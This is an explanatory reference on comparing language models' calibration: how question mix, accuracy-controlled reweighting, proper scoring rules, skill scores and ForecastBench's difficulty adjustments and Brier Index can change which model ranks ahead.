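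Contested questions and questions with wrong answer keys don't become easier in this way, so they make up a growing share of the remaining errors. If a model answered every sound question on a test correctly but disagreed with the key on the other 15%, it would score 85%. If it reported 99% confidence in its answers, it would look overconfident by 14 points. A calibration ranking of the best models on such a test would mostly measure how they handle disputed answers.

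Builders usually respond by making the test harder again. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September because models had saturated it, and its *AI Model Evaluations* page now lists the original HLE as a legacy test. Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 update of HLE-Rolling, a continually revised version of HLE, replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Such updates keep the test useful for measuring accuracy, but a model's calibration error may rise only because those easy questions are gone.

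A mild filter can also change the calibration ranking. For CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had all solved in all five attempts. This can't change how those seven rank on accuracy, since each loses the same number of correct answers, but it could change how they rank on calibration, because any underconfidence on the 30 easy problems no longer counts against a model.

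### How much does composition matter in practice?

Studies of leaderboards suggest that the choice of questions can change the order of closely matched models, while the broad order stays fairly stable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports 100 simulations in which researchers built 1,000-question tests in four ways: at random, in fixed proportions by subject, and with the subject mixes of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Changing the mix altered some models' ranks, reversed the order of some pairs and sometimes changed which model a buyer would choose, even when the overall order was stable.

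In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for questions that favor one family of models over another of similar ability. They used half of the developers' models to find questions with little of this bias, then ranked the other half on those questions alone. On five benchmarks, the rank correlation with the full test was between 0.900 and 0.948, so roughly 95% to 97% of model pairs kept their order. The order of nearly tied models changed more easily, and Zheng and Yang recommend that anyone reporting a lead of less than one point show that it holds when the questions change. On one of the five benchmarks, though, selecting questions this way had no reliably greater effect than selecting the same number at random.

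Rankings based on people's votes also depend on the mix of prompts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examines LMArena, where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Rankings differed sharply for maths and data-processing prompts and were unstable on politically contested ones. The paper also introduces a tool that lets users choose which kinds of prompt count and see how the ranking changes.

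These studies measure accuracy or preference, and calibration rankings may well be more sensitive to the choice of questions. A more capable model is usually more accurate on both easy and hard questions, so it often stays ahead when the mix changes. A lead in calibration doesn't tend to persist in this way, because the same high confidence that improves a model's calibration on easy questions worsens it on hard ones.

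### When one number is enough

Suppose a hospital picks 500 questions at random from those its staff asked an AI model last month, has specialists check several models' answers, and calculates one Brier score for each model across all 500. The hospital can use these pooled scores to compare the models on its own work, because random sampling weights each kind of question by how often staff ask it. Nobody has to decide which questions count as hard or contested.

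Splitting the data could even lead the hospital to a worse choice. With five strata of 100 questions each, the random error in each score would be about 2.2 times as large as in the pooled score, and some apparent crossovers would be noise. A single score fixed in advance also stops a developer from advertising whichever stratum its model happened to win. With the Brier score on a shared test, a model that leads on every kind of question also leads overall.

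The hospital would need to repeat the exercise if its questions changed, as they might once staff learned which ones the model handles badly. The hospital couldn't use HLE or Confidence Bench instead, because their makers chose questions to defeat models or to expose particular weaknesses, not to resemble a month of hospital work.

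## Should models be compared at equal accuracy?

The hospital in the last example wants the model that works best on its own questions, and a pooled score can identify it. But researchers often want to know only which model judges its own answers better, regardless of how many are right. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* argues that ordinary calibration scores can't answer this question because they reward accuracy, and proposes comparing models at equal accuracy instead.

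### How accuracy gets into the score

Suppose two models state 90% confidence in every answer. One is right 85% of the time and the other 60%. Neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, but the first has an ECE of 0.05 and the second 0.30.

The Brier score has the same property. If a model always states confidence *q* and has accuracy *a*, each right answer costs (1 − q)² and each wrong answer costs q²:

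B = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

When *q* is above 50%, the term 1 − 2q is negative, so the Brier score falls linearly as accuracy rises (lower is better). At 90% confidence, each extra 10 points of accuracy lowers the score by 0.08, and the two models score 0.13 and 0.33.

Confidence doesn't have to be constant for this to happen. Suppose both models average confidence μ₁ on their right answers and μ₀ on their wrong ones, and are overconfident in every bin. Then:

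ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With 95% confidence on right answers and 85% on wrong ones, 10 more points of accuracy lower the ECE by 0.09.

The researchers looked for this pattern in eight pairs of real models on five question sets. The correlation between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE was −0.670, so models with larger leads in accuracy tended to have larger leads in calibration. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, accuracy gaps account for about 45% of the variation in ECE gaps (0.67²), which is a large share but doesn't show that raw rankings mostly reflect accuracy. The 95% interval, from −0.81 to −0.45, may be too narrow because each pair appears five times.

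### Three ways to equalise accuracy

The proposed method, ACE (Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation), makes three separate comparisons.

The first method keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models have the same accuracy on these questions, so any difference in calibration must come from their confidence. This kept a median of 78% of the questions, and never less than 55%.

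The second method keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. To bring a model with accuracy a₁ down to a₂, the evaluator gives its right answers a weight of a₂/a₁ and its wrong answers a weight of (1 − a₂)/(1 − a₁). To lower accuracy from 80% to 60%, the evaluator weights right answers by 0.75 and wrong answers by 2. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40.

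The third gives both models the same answers to judge. The evaluator collects each model's answer to a question, asks both models how likely each answer is to be correct, and scores those ratings.

The three can disagree. On TriviaQA, the small model Qwen2.5-7B got 41% of the questions right and its larger sibling Qwen2.5-72B got 72%. These are their ECEs when they stated their confidence as a number:

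| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Same outcome only | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Reweighted to 41% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Shared answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model does better than the smaller one on the ordinary score and on shared answers, clearly worse after reweighting, and about the same on questions with the same outcome. It does badly after reweighting because it was very confident when it was wrong. The published Brier scores imply that the average penalty for a wrong answer was 0.64 for the larger model and at most 0.53 for the smaller one.

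### How often the order changes

Three of the eight pairs compare a small model with a large one from the same family (Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS). The other five compare a model with itself, either with reasoning switched on and off (Qwen3) or at high and low reasoning effort (GPT-OSS). The question sets are TriviaQA, FreshQA (up-to-date facts), GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning part of LiveBench. The researchers measured confidence in three ways (a stated number, P(True), and agreement among ten answers), which gives 120 combinations of pair, question set and measure.

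A reversal occurs when the model with the better ordinary score does worse in one of ACE's comparisons. The reversal rate varied with the confidence method, the metric and the comparison, reaching 53% for pairs that differ in size and 65% for pairs that differ in reasoning mode. On ECE, only 28.3% of cases had no reversal, but each case included three comparisons, any of which could reverse. Counted separately across both ECE and the Brier score, 265 of 720 comparisons (37%) reversed.

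Some of these reversals are noise. When the researchers resampled the questions 2,000 times, the median reversal reappeared in 91.9% of the samples, and 122 of the 265 reappeared in at least 95%. Under a stricter test, a reversal counted only if the ordinary lead and the opposite lead under ACE were both larger than chance would explain. The share of cases with at least one reversal then fell from 72% to 26% on ECE, and from 70% to 38% on the Brier score. Those rates are still high, since a reversal could change which model someone considers better calibrated.

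Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points, although they didn't become steadily more common as the gap grew further. They also appeared on tasks with partial credit. On a set of coding problems and a set of instructions with several requirements, Qwen2.5-72B had the better ordinary scores, but Qwen2.5-7B had the better scores in both ACE comparisons tried.

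In the published tables, the reweighted scores for GPT-OSS 20B versus GPT-OSS 120B are copies of the scores from each model's comparison with its own low-effort mode. On TriviaQA, the 20B score is for 52% accuracy and the 120B score is for 75%, so the two models aren't compared at equal accuracy. This pair supplies 15 of the 120 cases, and the reversal counts may be slightly off if they use these scores.

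Reweighting can also make a result depend on very few answers. GPT-OSS 120B got 93% of the LiveBench questions right at high effort. When the researchers reweighted its answers to an accuracy of 69%, its 14 wrong answers carried 31% of the total weight. All the models are open, so reversal rates could be different for commercial models.

### A penalty for honest confidence

A fair comparison of calibration should not find fault with a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose Model A always states 80% and is right 80% of the time, while Model B always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Reweighting gives these results:

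| | Model A's ECE | Model B's ECE | Model A's Brier score | Model B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Both at 60% accuracy | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Both at 80% accuracy | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Model B ranks higher when the models are compared at 60% accuracy, and Model A ranks higher at 80%, so their order depends on the target accuracy. ACE lowers the more accurate model to the other's accuracy, which favours Model B and reverses the Brier ranking, even though Model A's confidence was exactly right. The same-outcome comparison would favour Model A, because at least 75% of the answers that comparison keeps must be right, which is closer to Model A's 80% than to Model B's 60%.

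A model that is right less often should be less confident, but reweighting treats confidence as something that should stay the same when accuracy changes. If two models both state 90% confidence, one that gets 60% right is more overconfident than one that gets 85% right.

Reweighting also stops the Brier score from being a proper scoring rule, so a model no longer gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. Suppose a model believes that an answer has probability *p* of being right, and reports *r*. If right answers have weight *u* and wrong answers have weight *v*, its expected score is:

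u · p · (1 − r)² + v · (1 − p) · r²

The slope of this expression with respect to *r* is −2up(1 − r) + 2v(1 − p)r. Setting it to zero gives the best report:

r = up / (up + v(1 − p))

If *u* and *v* are equal, this is just *p*. Moving a model from 80% to 60% accuracy sets *u* to 0.75 and *v* to 2, so for a true probability of 80% the best report is:

r = (0.75 × 0.8) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.6 / 1.0 = 60%

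With the same weights, a model scores best by reporting 88% confidence when its true chance of being correct is 95%, and 27% when its true chance is 50%. A model that reports its true chances therefore scores worse than one that understates its confidence in this way on every answer.

In the same-outcome comparison, the best confidence for a model to report depends on its rival, even when the model's belief about its own answer stays the same. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting a question right and its rival has a 60% chance, independently. Both are right 48% of the time and both are wrong 8% of the time, so if the question stays in the comparison, the first model is right with probability 48/56, or 86%. Against a rival with a 30% chance, the figure would be 63%.

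The comparison on shared answers avoids this problem. Every answer in the pool counts once, whether it is right or wrong, so honest reporting still gives the best expected Brier score. However, it measures how well a model judges a pool that includes another model's answers, which isn't the same as its confidence in its own. Models that know more also keep an advantage, since they are usually better at spotting wrong answers.

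### The forecaster's dilemma

Statisticians had already found this problem in forecasts of rare events. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that the public tends to check forecasts only after a disaster. If people judge forecasters only then, those who always predict disaster do best. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, for example, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists later won their appeal.

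Lerch and colleagues showed this with a simulation. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, while an "extremist" added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But on the roughly 5% of outcomes above a high threshold, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

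They also give the general rule. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by reporting its true probabilities multiplied by the same weights and rescaled to add up to 1. The formula for *r* above is this rule for two outcomes, right and wrong.

In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts sales of thousands of products. A manager later looks at the products that sold nothing. Their forecasts were all above zero, because expected sales can't be negative, so the manager might conclude that the forecasts were too high, even if they were perfectly calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping products by forecast instead, then checking, for example, whether those with a forecast of ten sold ten on average.

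Ordinary ECE already does this because it groups answers by stated confidence. ACE's reweighting keeps those groups but changes the measured accuracy in each. If 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right, the weights in the earlier example lower that group's measured accuracy to 60%.

Lerch and colleagues recommend modified scores that emphasise extreme events and remain proper. In their simulation, the good forecaster ranks first again under these scores. Such scores suit quantities like rainfall or economic growth, where an evaluator may care most about one part of the range. They are less useful when an answer can only be right or wrong. One of them, the censored likelihood score, becomes the ordinary logarithmic score if all the emphasis goes on right answers.

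### A diagnostic or a ranking?

ACE's defenders can reply that nobody has to train a model on it. The researchers describe it as a diagnostic to use alongside ordinary scores, and a diagnostic doesn't need to reward honesty if no one is trying to score well on it. Sorting answers by outcome can be informative. For example, on questions that both models get wrong, it shows which one sounds more certain and is therefore more likely to mislead someone.

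This answers the objection about incentives but not the one about calibrated models. Model A wasn't optimised to score well, and it still scored worse than Model B after reweighting. A reversal under ACE is therefore good evidence that a lead depended on accuracy, but it doesn't show that the former leader is worse calibrated. The researchers also recommend reporting the reweighted score by default. If leaderboards followed that advice, developers would have a reason to optimise for that score, and the incentive problem would return.

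### Other ways to allow for accuracy

To compare models on harder questions, an evaluator can group the questions by difficulty before any model answers them. Reweighting a model's answers to lower its accuracy doesn't give the same result. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and its accuracy matches in both cases. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70%. On a test with only hard questions, its accuracy would be 50% and its ECE zero. Reweighting the mixed test to 50% accuracy instead gives an ECE of 0.16, because it gives wrong answers more weight without adding harder questions, on which the model would state lower confidence.

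Fixed strata show which model's confidence is more reliable on a given kind of question, including any advantage that comes from knowing more. They don't make the models equally accurate, but this comparison doesn't require that.

Another approach is to recalibrate all the models before comparing them. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, recommended this for image classifiers after finding that the ranking of methods could depend on the temperature used to scale their probabilities. They split the test set in half, found the best temperature on each half and applied it to the other. This prevents a model from ranking lower merely because its probabilities are all too high or too low.

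*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this can make in scientific forecasting. The researchers asked models for the probability that each of 6,000 biological hypotheses was supported by an experiment the models hadn't seen. Half of the hypotheses were supported, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Ibis0 is a small open model that the researchers trained for this task, and the table shows the version that outputs a probability directly. The calibration error is a version of ECE without bins.

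| | Brier score, as stated | Brier score, recalibrated | Calibration error, as stated | Calibration error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.260 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.031 |
| Ibis0 | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.066 | 0.021 |

The probabilities that the two commercial models stated were no better than always saying 50%. Recalibration made them clearly better than that and removed most of Ibis0's lead. The table also shows why every model needs the same treatment. If only GPT-5.6 Sol were recalibrated, its calibration error of 0.024 would look much better than Ibis0's 0.066. With both recalibrated, their errors are about equal.

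Comparing models after recalibration shows which would give the best probabilities to a user who can correct them first. That user needs labelled examples from the same field. Igoe and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each of three areas of biology, and warn that the method can't be used for a new kind of experiment with no past results. Someone who just reads the number in a chatbot's reply needs a comparison of the uncorrected probabilities.

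Recalibration doesn't remove the effect of accuracy either. In the image-classifier study, the correlation between accuracy and the log-likelihood, another proper score, was above 0.86 before recalibration and above 0.95 afterwards. After recalibration, most of the remaining difference between models comes from how accurate they are. Igoe and colleagues avoid part of this problem because all their models forecast the same events. When each model's confidence is scored on its own answers, the right and wrong answers to be told apart differ from model to model. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that even AUROC isn't directly comparable between models then.

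Some researchers instead measure how much a model's confidence reveals about whether it is right. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. Six of the ten answers scored at the start of this reference are right, which gives 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Knowing Model A's confidence is enough to tell whether an answer at 0.9 or 0.5 is right, but only half of the four answers at 0.7 are right, so 0.40 bits remain. Model A's confidence therefore removes 59% of the uncertainty, while Model B's removes none because it is always 60%. In that study, the least accurate model had the most informative confidence. The measure ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so it is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

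Psychologists have a related measure, the M-ratio, which compares how well someone judges their own answers with how well they do the task. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) recommends using it to control for performance, but *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio is independent of performance.

The simplest option is to report accuracy beside calibration, but ECE and accuracy together aren't enough. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced every confidence from an image classifier with the classifier's average accuracy on 10,000 other images. Its ECE on the test images was 0.002, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling, with the same accuracy of 85%. But, as in the ten-answer example, the averaging made its Brier score worse,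 at 0.275 against 0.220. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend always publishing a proper score as well.

These three figures suit someone choosing between whole models. A buyer can't get Qwen2.5-72B with the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, so comparing the two at 41% accuracy has little bearing on the choice. On TriviaQA, the larger model is right far more often and has a better ECE and Brier score. Its high confidence when wrong is a good reason to check its answers, but not to prefer the smaller model.

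## Which reporting practices of forecasters carry over?

Weather services and forecasting tournaments have long compared forecasters on mixed sets of questions. Most of their methods assume that everyone predicts the same events and that the outcome eventually becomes known. In question-answering tests, however, models often predict different events, because each model predicts whether its own answer is right. When a question is contested, the right answer may also never become known.

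### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Where it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day gets a Brier score of 0.09 without looking at the sky. Meteorologists therefore often report a *skill score*, which compares a forecaster with a simple reference. The usual reference always states the event's long-run frequency, or base rate:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

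A perfect forecaster scores 1, a forecaster who only matches the reference scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show that pooling different places can credit a forecaster with skill that doesn't exist. They imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather, so the best possible forecast is each island's base rate. Suppose the temperature rises above zero on 90% of days on the warm island and 10% of days on the cold one, and a forecaster states those two numbers every day:

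| | Forecaster's Brier score | Reference forecast | Reference's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm island | 0.09 | 90% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Cold island | 0.09 | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Pooled | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.64 |

A forecaster's pooled score includes credit for knowing which island is warmer, which everyone already knows. This false credit grows with the difference between the islands' climates. It also makes good and mediocre forecasters harder to tell apart, because both get most of their score from it.

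The remedy is to calculate skill separately for places with similar base rates, then average the results, weighted by the number of forecasts. On the islands, this gives a skill of zero. Hamill and Juras also tried it on 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which measures how often forecast and observed heavy rain coincide, after correcting for hits expected by chance. The score was 0.415 when they pooled all the places, and about 0.28 when they sorted the places into six groups by how often heavy rain fell and averaged the groups' scores.

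Pooling can also give one place nearly all the weight. In another island example, the forecasts for one island are worthless (threat score −0.002) and those for the other are good (0.533). The pooled score is 0.499, far above the two scores' average of 0.265, because nearly all the correct warnings come from the second island.

### When the base rate is a model's own accuracy

When a model states confidence in its own answers, the event being forecast is that the answer is right, so the base rate is the model's accuracy, which can be calculated on any test with an answer key. The model in the earlier example states 90% on every easy question and 60% on every contested one, and is right exactly that often. With equal numbers of each, its Brier score is 0.165. A constant forecast of 75%, its overall accuracy, would score 0.1875. The model's pooled skill is therefore 0.12, but its skill within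 each stratum is zero.

Whether that 0.12 is real skill depends on the user. A drop in the model's confidence to 60% is useful to someone who can't tell which questions are contested, but it doesn't help a lawyer who asks only contested questions decide which answers to trust. Unlike the islanders, who know which island they are on, many users of AI models don't know whether their question is contested, so an evaluator should publish both figures.

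Skill scores are less suitable for ranking models, because each model is compared with its own reference. Suppose Model A is right 95% of the time and always states 85% confidence, while Model B is right 60% of the time and always states 70%. Each is off by 10 points, which adds 0.01 to its Brier score. But Model A's skill is −0.21 and Model B's is −0.04, because skill divides that 0.01 by the reference's Brier score, which is 0.0475 for Model A and 0.24 for Model B.

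A test can avoid this by asking every model for a probability for each answer option. All the models then predict the same events, as weather forecasters do, so they can share one reference. But averaging skill across strata still changes how much each stratum counts. In the earlier crossover example, Model A led by 0.03 on easy questions and Model B by 0.06 on contested ones, so Model B moved ahead once more than a third of the questions were contested. If a shared reference scores 0.09 on easy questions and 0.24 on contested ones, the leads in skill are 0.33 and 0.25, and Model B moves ahead only once more than 57% of the questions are contested.

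Small strata can also make a model seem to have negative skill even though its confidence is exactly right. If a model is right 60% of the time in the long run and always states 60%, its Brier score is about 0.24. When an evaluator estimates the base rate from only ten answers, the estimate fits those answers too well, so the reference has an expected score of 0.216, which is better than the model's.

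Hamill and Juras recommend checking that a forecast known to have no skill scores zero. An evaluator can easily do the same before publishing a leaderboard by scoring a hypothetical model that is given only the accuracy for each stratum.

### A tournament on many topics

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a four-year tournament with questions on elections, disease, financial markets and conflicts. Competitors updated their forecasts every day. Some questions closed within a week and others stayed open for months, so the organisers gave each question equal weight by averaging its daily Brier scores before averaging across questions.

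Murphy's decomposition, which splits the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, assumes that every forecast counts equally. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, extended it to forecasts with different weights. For a single type of event, with weights that add up to 1:

B = Σₖ Wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ Wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

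Here Wₖ is the total weight of the forecasts in bin k, cₖ is the probability stated in that bin, aₖ is the event's weighted frequency in the bin, and ā is its weighted frequency overall.

AI evaluators can use this formula directly. If contested questions make up 10% of a test but 30% of a buyer's work, the evaluator counts each contested answer three times as much as before and each other answer 0.78 times as much. The formula then gives the model's reliability and resolution for the buyer's mix. These weights depend on the question, not on whether the answer was right, so the Brier score remains proper.

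Merkle and Hartman also had to deal with inconsistent labels. "Outcome A" might be a war in one question and a higher interest rate in the next, so the frequency of outcome A means nothing, yet it affects the reliability and resolution terms. They therefore shuffled the order of the outcomes on every question many times and averaged the results. A test of an AI model needs this step if the model must give a probability for every option, but not if it only states its confidence in its own answer, because the event is then always "this answer is right".

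They applied the method to four forecasting systems, each of which had made daily forecasts on the same 76 questions. These Brier scores add up the errors for all the possible outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2:

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 |
| System 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 |
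| System 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 |
| System 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

The systems' ranking by miscalibration is the exact reverse of their ranking by discrimination. The method doesn't change the overall order, because the terms still add up to the Brier score apart from a small rounding effect, but it helps explain that order. System 2 comes first because its discrimination is close to System 1's and its miscalibration is much lower.

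System 2's lead over System 3 in discrimination was larger than the variation from shuffling the labels, but the difference in miscalibration wasn't. The variation from shuffling understates the uncertainty because it doesn't show how the systems would compare on another 76 questions.

The method requires every system to forecast every question, which is usually possible in a question-answering test unless a model refuses to answer. The method also requires an outcome for every question, which a contested question may never have.

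### When experts dispute what happened

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on an almost 20-year project in which experts forecast political and economic events. They rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory.

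Hedgehogs could object that they had faced harder questions, or that Tetlock had misjudged what happened. Tetlock adjusts the scores for both complaints in the book's technical appendix. The difficulty adjustment, like a skill score, compares each expert's forecasts with one based on the base rate. The controversy adjustment allows for reasonable disagreement about the outcome. These adjustments didn't put the hedgehogs ahead.

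The controversy adjustment is especially useful for contested questions, because it doesn't require the evaluator to pick one correct answer. An evaluator can score the models under each defensible answer key and publish the range. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the official key and a rival key differ on ten of them. Both models get 75 of the other 90 right. On the disputed ten, Model A matches the official key nine times and the rival key once, while Model B matches each key five times.

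| | Confidence | Brier score, official key | Brier score, rival key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| Model B | 75% | 0.163 | 0.163 |

Model A leads under the official key and Model B under the rival one, so the test doesn't establish which is better. If one model had led under both, the dispute wouldn't have mattered for the ranking. This method suits questions with a few serious answers, but not disputes that are only about values.

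### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Forecasters in tournaments often choose which questions to answer. As Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, point out, a forecaster's average Brier score then depends on that choice. One solution is a *peer score*, which compares forecasters only on questions they have both answered. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses this version:

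Peer score = 100 × the average of (ln p − ln pᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and pᵢ is the probability that another forecaster gave to it. If a forecaster said 80% and two others said 60% and 40%, the peer score is 49. On a question with a more surprising outcome, a forecaster who said 30% when the others said 20% and 10% scores 75. The second score is higher, even though the forecaster gave the outcome a lower probability, because 30% is a larger multiple of the others' probabilities than 80% was.

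Metaculus has used head-to-head scores to compare a team of the best AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. A negative score means that the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from chance.

When everyone answers every question, peer scores rank forecasters in the same order as the underlying score, because they subtract the same average amount from everyone's score, apart from a constant factor. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) makes the same argument about subtracting a market's score. Peer scores are therefore most useful when some answers are missing.

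Evaluators could limit how much refusals distort the results of a question-answering test by comparing two models only on questions that both answered, although this would still favour a model that refuses whenever it is unsure. Like the Brier score, this comparison would reward accuracy as well as calibration.

### How ForecastBench combines two kinds of question

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It also includes forecasts from superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes its two strata of questions. Each round has 250 *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and conflict records, and 250 *market questions*, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by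 2030, which come from forecasting platforms. The leaderboard scores each stratum separately and then averages the two scores.

New models keep arriving while old questions resolve, so forecasters have often answered different questions. ForecastBench handles this by adjusting for difficulty. For dataset questions, it fits a *two-way fixed effects* model:

Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance

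Subtracting the question's effect removes the advantage of answering easy questions. In the earlier example of a reversal, Model B was better on both easy and hard questions but had the worse pooled Brier score (0.230 against 0.102), because 90 of its 100 questions were hard, compared with 10 of Model A's. A hard question adds an estimated 0.21 to the Brier score. After subtracting 0.21 for each hard question, Model A scores 0.081 and Model B scores 0.041, so Model B correctly ranks first.

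For market questions on the main leaderboard, the adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reports that the institute compared several methods in simulations. The institute's difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

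A question-answering test could use the same fixed-effects model if enough AI models answered enough of the same questions. The fixed-effects model assumes that a hard question is harder by the same amount for every AI model. That assumption fails when two AI models swap ranks between easy and contested questions, so subtracting one difficulty estimate per question can't produce a ranking that holds for every mix of questions.

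The market adjustment has a similar weakness. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore favours forecasters who happened to get hard questions. Correcting for this would have made almost no difference for the superforecasters.

### The Brier Index

In 2026 ForecastBench began to report its scores on a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

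Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The index gives perfect foresight a score of 100 and a constant forecast of 50% a score of 50. It is easier to read than a squared error, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. Kučinskas and colleagues first called it strictly proper and then corrected the mistake. On a single question, a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of "yes" gets the best expected index by reporting 100%. With ten independent questions, the best report is already very close to what the forecaster believes.

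Converting Brier scores to the index after averaging leaves the ranking unchanged, but converting each stratum's score before averaging can alter it. Suppose Model A has Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.16 in two equal strata, and Model B has 0.08 in both. Model B has the better average Brier score, 0.080 against 0.085. But Model A's indices are 90 and 60, which gives it the better average index, 75 against 72. An AI leaderboard that adopts the index should therefore average the Brier scores first.

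### Does the order differ between the two halves?

In the October 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 did best among the AI models on dataset questions, while GPT-4.5 did best on market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the recent market prices included in the prompts for market questions, which is a simpler explanation than each model being better at forecasting one type of question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of them.

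AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* dates this to May 2026. By July, a preliminary leaderboard limited to dataset questions had 17 submissions ahead of the superforecasters. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI had just become the first to pass the superforecasters.

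The latest figures, which Dominus took from the leaderboard in August, show how the market half changed:

| | Superforecasters, market questions | Best AI system, market questions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points even though they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all market questions before converting scores to the index. As newer, harder questions resolved, that average rose by 37%, and the index fell for everyone with unchanged forecasts. The calculation for August was:

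- superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's, on the same questions: 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173
- average difficulty of all market questions: 0.0769
- index: (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 75.6

Cassi's lead of one point is well within the margin of error. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who just copied the price from the prompt would score 70.9, at least as high as three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard. Calibration tests could likewise publish the score for repeating whatever number or hint their prompts contain.

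### The dispute over the human scores

The superforecasters' overall score is based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. The two groups are weighted equally, so each market question affects the score about nine times as much as each dataset question. Equal weighting keeps the dataset questions from dominating the score, but it also makes the score more sensitive to chance in the market questions.

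In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects to how the benchmark compares superforecasters with AI systems. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. It points out that AI systems are now answering different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The superforecasters also worked under time pressure and without teams.

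After the institute announced parity, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, resemble dataset questions. If so, the two groups don't separate routine forecasting from judgment about novel events very well.

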